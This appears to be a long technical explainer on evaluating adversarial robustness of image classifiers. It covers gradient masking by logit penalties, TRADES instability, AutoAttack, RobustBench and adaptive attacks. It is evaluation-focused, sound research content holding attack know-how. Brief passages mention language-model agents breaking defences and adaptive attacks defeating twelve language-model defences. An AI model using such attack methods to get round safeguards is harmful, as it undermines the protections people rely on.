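| Runs per image | Chance of finding the example | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

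In a real network, q varies from image to image. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs for individual MNIST images on their CLP network. They marked a loss of 2.3, above which the true class has a probability below 0.1. The other nine classes then share more than 0.9, so at least one of them must be more probable than the true class. For some images, only a few starts led to a high loss.

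This also explains why more steps can't always replace more restarts. In the one-pixel example, a run that starts at 0 still fails after a million steps, while a run that starts at 7 begins at an adversarial example.

### What a logit penalty rewards

The cheapest way to reduce a logit penalty is to make all the logits smaller. In the earlier example of ALP, the squared differences between the clean and attacked logits added up to 13. Halving every logit lowers that total to 3.25, although the network still misclassifies the attacked image. Summers and Dinneen show this in general by writing the logits as a common scale γ times fixed values a and b for the clean and attacked images:

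½ (γa − γb)²

The derivative with respect to γ is γ(a − b)², so training on this term alone always moves γ towards zero. The cross-entropy loss prevents the logits from vanishing, because it falls when the true class's logit is well above the others.

Shrinking the logits leaves the signs of the margin's gradient unchanged, so it doesn't make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. But training can also reduce the ALP penalty by shaping the loss surface so that PGD misses them. The penalty compares the clean image only with the image that the training attack found, so it doesn't account for worse images elsewhere in the ball.

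In the one-pixel example without the ripple, the attack changes M by 1.2, so a penalty on the squared change would be 1.44. The network could reduce the penalty to 0.16 by becoming less sensitive to the pixel, with a slope of 0.05 instead of 0.15. M would then be −0.6 at δ = 8, so the image would be safe. But the ripple also reduces the penalty, to at most 0.33, by trapping the attack at 2 and 4. Both changes look like progress during training, but only the smaller slope makes the network robust.

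PGD training has the same weakness in principle, since its loss also falls if the attack gets stuck. The clean images in ALP's loss may make this more likely. The network can lower its loss on them by using fragile features, and it can keep those features if the training attack fails to exploit them. This would fit Xie and Yuille's results, in which robustness rose when they left out the clean images or gave the training attack more steps. But they also found that separate normalisation layers largely removed the problem, so the clean loss can't be the whole cause.

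CLP and logit squeezing use no attack during training, so they don't directly reward a network for making an attack get stuck, but they do very little to prevent it. A penalty on the size of the logits restricts their values at the training images but not how steeply they change between those images. The ripple above adds only about 0.005 to the average square of the margin. Mosbach and colleagues documented the distorted surfaces but did not establish how training without an attack produces them.

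### Two TRADES runs with different random seeds

TRADES, which penalises the difference between a network's predictions for clean and attacked images, resembles ALP closely enough to raise the same concern. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* reports two runs on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer residual network. They used the same settings and differed only in the random seed:

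| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A developer who measured only clean accuracy and PGD-10 accuracy would choose the unstable network, which is about half as robust as the other. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did far more damage to the unstable network than PGD did. PGD is a white-box attack and has more information than Square Attack, so this result is strong evidence of gradient masking.

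The researchers then repeated the training ten times for each combination of settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. These are the numbers of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Penalty weight β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
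| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also helped, reducing the number of unstable runs from ten to none with β = 3 and batches of 128. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10. With batches of 256, it affected one run in six at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. Zhang and colleagues used β = 6 for their main CIFAR-10 result, and most of the robustness they reported remained under AutoAttack. Teymourian and colleagues used the same value for their TRADES baseline in 2026.

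The researchers attribute the instability to the penalty, because it compares two sets of predictions instead of comparing the prediction for the attacked image with its label. When one run became unstable, the penalty's gradient with respect to the network's weights spiked, while the gradient of the clean loss stayed fairly steady. In some epochs, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. But the table shows that the problem shrinks as the penalty's weight, β, grows, which suggests that the penalty isn't harmful in itself. One explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that a penalty with a small β might be too weak to make the network stop using fragile features, so the network masks them to lower the penalty instead.

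### Checking whether the attack has converged

To detect instability during training, the researchers used a measure that Yisen Wang's group had proposed in 2019, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It uses the gradient at the attack's final image x_k to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the ball around the original image x:

FOSC(x_k) = max_(x′) (x′ − x_k) · ∇L(x_k) = ε‖∇L(x_k)‖₁ − (x_k − x) · ∇L(x_k)

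Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the attack has reached a corner of the ball and every entry of the gradient still points outwards, the FOSC is zero, because no allowed move would raise the loss according to the gradient. In the one-pixel example without the ripple, PGD ends at δ = 8 and the FOSC is zero. With the ripple, the slope at δ = 4 is −0.23. If the slope stayed the same, moving 12 units to the other edge of the ball, at δ = −8, would raise the loss by 2.8, so the FOSC is 2.8.

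A second measure is the average cosine similarity between the gradient signs at different steps of the attack. It falls when the attack keeps changing direction. In the unstable CIFAR-100 run, both measures changed sharply around epoch 102, while PGD-10 accuracy moved only slightly.

Some unstable runs recovered on their own, usually after a brief drop in clean accuracy on the training images. The researchers imitated this by adding Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of an epoch whenever the FOSC exceeded a threshold in the previous epoch. They also excluded checkpoints with a high FOSC from selection. For the seeds that had produced unstable runs, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs, while PGD-10 accuracy fell from 27.6% to 24.5%. Checking the FOSC adds little computation, because validation already computes the attacks and their gradients.

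A low FOSC isn't evidence of robustness. The FOSC is zero if the network is so confident that every gradient is zero, even though the attack never moved. It is also zero if the attack stops exactly at a low local maximum of the loss inside the ball. The measure works for the unstable TRADES runs because the attack on those networks doesn't converge.

### Other penalties under AutoAttack

Logit pairing is one of many methods that try to make a network robust by changing the training objective. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation create training images by changing the features the network computes, instead of only raising the loss for the true label. Jacobian regularisation acts on the gradient with respect to the input, manifold regularisation encourages similar outputs for nearby inputs, and the restricted hidden space method separates the classes inside the network. Curvature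 regularisation penalises changes in the gradient around each image, and local linearisation penalises departures from a linear loss.

The table gives the originally reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and the accuracy that Croce and Hein measured with Auto-PGD and AutoAttack. They did not test manifold regularisation, so its figures come from RobustBench:

| Method | Clean | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logits ratio | AutoAttack |
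|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | – | – | – | 1.35% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 0.26% |
| Curvature regularisation | 83.11% | 41.4% | 41.72% | 38.50% | 38.50% |
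| Local linearisation | 86.28% | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 52.84% |
| PGD training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation look like cases of masking. Their accuracy stays above the reported figures under a well-tuned attack with cross-entropy, but changing the attack's loss lowers it by 27 and 34 points, respectively. About 36% accuracy remains, so both methods provide robustness, but less than PGD training, although the original papers reported far more.

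Jacobian regularisation and the restricted hidden space method seem to have looked robust simply because their original tests were too weak to find adversarial examples. Auto-PGD with ordinary cross-entropy already lowers their accuracy to 2% and 8%, so the gradients do lead to such examples. A collapse in accuracy under AutoAttack therefore doesn't by itself show that a penalty masked the gradient.

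Local linearisation held up completely. Its penalty includes the largest difference in the ball between the true loss and a linear prediction from the original image:

max_δ | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇_x L(x) |

If M in the one-pixel example stands for the loss, this difference is zero without the ripple. With the ripple, extrapolating the slope at the original image gives a rise of 4.4 at δ = 8, but the actual rise is 1.26, a difference of 3.1. The penalty therefore discourages loss surfaces where PGD would get stuck. GradAlign has a similar effect because it keeps gradient directions consistent. Training still has to search for the largest difference and could miss it, but the AutoAttack result suggests that this was not a serious problem.

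The score also held up because the original test was unusually thorough, using 200 steps and 180 restarts. The table doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. PGD training with early stopping reached 53.42% under AutoAttack, although on a larger network, so the better result may come partly from the rest of the training recipe.

### The case for logit regularisation

Summers and Dinneen defend penalties on the logits as an addition to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding logit squeezing to PGD training gave slightly more than half the improvement that ALP gave. Adding squeezing to ALP lowered robustness at every strength they tried. These results suggest that much of ALP's benefit under the 10-step attack comes from smaller logits rather than from the pairing. They used attacks of up to 1,000 steps in their wider tests, and they argue that Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet result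 did not refute ALP's gains on smaller datasets.

They also trained networks on clean images alone with label smoothing, and some reached more than 40% accuracy under PGD-10. With a smoothing strength of 0.75 and ten classes, the target probability is 0.25 for the true class and 0.083 for each of the others. The loss is therefore lowest when the true class's logit exceeds the others by log 3, or about 1.1. The trained network's logits spanned only about 1.2, compared with about 20 without smoothing.

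The 40% figure is weak evidence of robustness. A smoothing strength of 0.01 raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually. One would expect this pattern if smoothing mainly hindered attacks that take a single large step. Summers and Dinneen say they can't explain it. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* also cites a 2021 study of gradient masking caused by label smoothing. The case for a logit penalty is stronger when training also includes attacked images with their correct labels, but Mosbach and colleagues found that even then a small lead can disappear after thousands of restarts.

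Logit penalties are still in use. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a training method that masks parts of the input. The resulting model resisted standard gradient attacks but had almost no accuracy under Auto-PGD with the logits-ratio loss. Adding a penalty on logit variance and a term that encourages consistent predictions raised that accuracy substantially but lowered accuracy somewhat under cross-entropy attacks. The penalty seems to have corrected a weakness that depended on the choice of loss. But Auto-PGD also follows gradients, so higher accuracy under it can't rule out a loss surface that traps gradient attacks in general.

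## Testing a defence so that its score holds

A high score under attack may only mean that the attack was too weak, so a good evaluation runs a series of tests, each of which can expose a failure that the earlier ones would miss. Most of the tests below come from the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

### The tests in order

The developer decides on the threat model before running any attack. Otherwise the developer could dismiss every successful attack as out of scope, and a critic could claim to have broken the defence with changes it was never meant to withstand. The attacker should know how the whole defence works. As in cryptography, the developer may keep a value secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the model.

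The next test is to run PGD for more steps until accuracy stops falling. If doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy, the attack hadn't converged and the earlier score was too high. This test would have shown that ALP's ImageNet score was too high. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually converge within 1,000 steps of size 1/255, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million.

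Accuracy can also stop falling because PGD is alternating between two images or taking steps too small to cross the ball. Repeating the attack with several step sizes catches both problems. Random restarts help when most starting points lead to low peaks in the loss and only a few lead to an adversarial example. Ten starts are often enough, although the logit-squeezing network on MNIST needed thousands.

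Changing the loss catches gradients that have rounded to zero. The tester should also attack each wrong class in turn, because an untargeted attack may lower the true class's score without raising any one wrong class's score enough to change the prediction. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that kept 48.41% accuracy under an untargeted attack with the logits-ratio loss, but only 35.93% when the attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately.

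An attack that doesn't use gradients can expose gradient masking that remains after these changes. Square Attack needs the model's scores, while the Boundary Attack needs only the predicted class, so it also works when a defence rounds or hides the scores. Neither is a good test of a model that makes random choices. For such a model, it is better to average the gradient over many random choices.

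Finally, the tester studies how the defence works and designs an adaptive attack against it. This attack can break a defence that stops every standard attack only because of a quirk in its design.

### Checks on the attack itself

Some results are impossible if the attacks work properly. With no limit on the change, accuracy must fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. If each pixel can change by half its range, accuracy should already be no better than guessing. One defence's developers allowed changes this large on MNIST, but their attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took this as a sign that the attacks were inadequate.

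A larger ε should never make an attack less successful, and an attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. White-box attacks should also beat black-box attacks, since an attacker with full access can run both. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two image by image, because their average success rates can be similar even if only the black-box attack succeeds on some images. If adding random noise to an image a few hundred thousand times produces an adversarial example that PGD missed, the PGD attack needs improving.

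The tester should also run the attack on the same model without its defence. If the attack fails there too, the attack code probably contains a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues found such a mistake in the evaluation of a defence that detects adversarial examples. The developers' version of PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss, a much larger gap than usual. Their code had left out the sign function, so the attack barely changed the input when the cross-entropy gradient was small.

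Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that PGD training, one of the strongest defences at the time, doesn't meet every item on it.

### AutoAttack and its step size

AutoAttack, still the standard tool according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), combines several of these tests. Its four attacks are:

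- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one untargeted run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), in nine targeted runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, in one run of 5,000 queries.

The targeted version of the DLR loss, for a target class t, is

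−(z_y − z_t) / ( z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2 )

where z_(1), z_(3) and z_(4) are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The untargeted version divides by z_(1) − z_(3). If the target were the third-highest class and the true class the highest, that loss would always equal −1 and give the attack no gradient. Using the average of the third and fourth logits avoids this.

Auto-PGD needs no tuning because it starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it according to the attack's progress. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss hasn't improved since the previous check and the step size wasn't halved then. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous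 move.

In the one-pixel example with the ripple, PGD with steps of 2 alternated between 2 and 4. Auto-PGD's first step from δ = 0 would have length 16, taking it straight to the edge of the ball at 8, where the network is wrong. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 real networks. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD did better on 32 of them. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where constant steps of 2ε worked best.

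### Why four attacks, and how to score them

Each attack fails badly on some networks. These are the accuracies that Croce and Hein measured under the separate attacks and under all four together. The first row is the CIFAR-10 network described earlier whose gradients round to zero:

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-set control, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
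| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all network, whose clean accuracy is 79.28%. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable attack. It never left accuracy more than 12 points higher than the best single attack did. With the cross-entropy loss, the gap reached 89 points.

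AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of its attacks. Suppose a model classifies all ten test images correctly. Attack A then finds adversarial examples for images 1 to 4, and attack B for images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but only images 7 to 10 survive both, so robust accuracy is 40%. On a real network trained with bilateral adversarial training, a 2019 method, accuracy was 31.19% under the strongest single attack and 29.35% under all four.

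For 48 of 49 models with no random component, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The problem persists with newer methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 for its own fast training method at 8/255, but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

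### RobustBench's rules and its corrected entries

RobustBench tests models with a fixed set of attacks, so it restricts entries to models that suit those attacks. Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that classify with some randomness, and models that run an optimisation loop for each prediction. They argue that unproven defences of these kinds often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They would relax the rules if reliable standard tests for such models became available.

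A new entry also needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained network with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers can temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified.

AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have run. The rule came from the k-winners-take-all entry, where the drop was more than 10 points. The network's developers had reported 52.4% accuracy, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.50%. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced that to 7.40%.

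Stronger tests have also lowered the scores of more recent entries. These are the figures on RobustBench in April 2026. The base network is the model to which the developers added their defence:

| Defence | Best known accuracy of base network | With defence, AutoAttack | With defence, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
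| Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all | – | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse and the neural ODE both seemed to improve a robust network under AutoAttack, but under stronger tests each scored lower than the network it started from. For MeanSparse, the stronger test was Auto-PGD with the kind of gradient approximation that Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding.

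A neural ODE contains a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Adversarial examples built on the base network and transferred to the defended one were enough to break this defence. The leaderboard marks the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all results as potentially unreliable under AutoAttack, but not the MeanSparse results, so a result without a warning may still be unreliable.

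### Attacks designed for one defence

Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the claimed robustness of every defence using existing techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering how to adapt it to their own.

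The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to an image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss stays almost flat and then jumps, and the gradient doesn't show these jumps. The developers had tested the defence with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy. Transfer attacks often succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

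Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average gradient around each image from 20,000 random perturbations. In 100 steps, this attack cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The defence had undone the benefit of adversarial training, because the attack used in training couldn't find adversarial examples.

Another defence added noise to each image and rejected the image if its logits changed too much. Standard attacks were easy to detect because PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong class, while attacks that minimise the change to the image produce images too close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues made the attacked image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class, and averaged this objective over the noise. The detection rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to zero.

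A defence can also look strong because the attack optimises the wrong objective. One of the thirteen defences used a separate detector for each class and chose the class with the highest score. The developers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class, "cat", scores 3 and "dog" scores 1, raising them to 8 and 6 improves the attack's objective from 1 to 6, but the defence still answers "cat". A second attack maximised the target class's score minus the highest detector score, and targeted each wrong class in turn. It lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%. This defence had looked sound to Tramèr and colleagues when they first read the paper.

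"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand, since for any fixed attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences the paper examines, and it only partly broke two that the paper's hand-designed attacks broke completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images.

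### Comparing defences that face different attacks

Adaptive attacks are hard to standardise. If one defence keeps 50% accuracy under its own adaptive attack and another keeps 45% under a different one, the first may be more robust, or its attacker may have been less skilful or less persistent. Croce and colleagues also point to RobustML, an earlier website that relied entirely on outside evaluations and received too few to stay current. They therefore test every defence with AutoAttack as a minimum and replace the result when someone submits a stronger attack. This is a sensible compromise, but popular or highly ranked models probably attract more attackers, so their scores may be closer to their true robustness.

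Automation could reduce the work of building adaptive attacks. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) mentions a 2021 tool that assembles them automatically, but says that most adaptive attacks still assume full access to the model and that black-box ones are largely unexplored. It also shows that adaptive attacks can bypass leading defences that change a model's output scores but not its answer.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could break defences on their own. The agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of real defences, while a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Success on exercises is therefore a poor guide to success on research code. These results date from March 2025, before several generations of more capable models, so they don't show what current agents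 could do.

Standard attacks also need testing. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that comparisons between attacks often use different models, unchecked code and unequal amounts of computation. Its benchmark runs implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result. The ranking helps a tester choose which attack to try first, but an attack that ranks highly on known models can still fail on a new defence.

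Recent reviews describe the same cycle of claims and corrections. One defence, diffusion purification, uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classification. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the defence's robustness had been overstated because evaluators used flawed gradients and judged each image from a single random cleaning. Taking a majority vote over several cleanings didn't make it robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks completely or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models.

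### What a proof can add

No later attack within the threat model can reduce accuracy below a certified bound. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3 of the pixel range. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 points apart. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench lists a network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack.

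These results also show that AutoAttack can come very close to the worst case. But both networks were trained to be easy to verify, and the CIFAR-10 network has only 44.73% clean accuracy. AutoAttack may be less accurate on networks with no useful lower bound. RobustBench leaves lower bounds out because they are often far too low for such networks.

Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, can provide guarantees for larger networks. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and that the method takes a lot of extra computation.

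A certificate also applies only to the images and changes included in its proof. A proven 93.32% on the MNIST test set is no guarantee for a new digit, as Carlini and colleagues point out about such proofs in general. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that fall outside the certified ball but are still hard to see. The altered image can then receive a certificate for the wrong class. That certificate may correctly guarantee that small changes to the altered image won't change the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is right.
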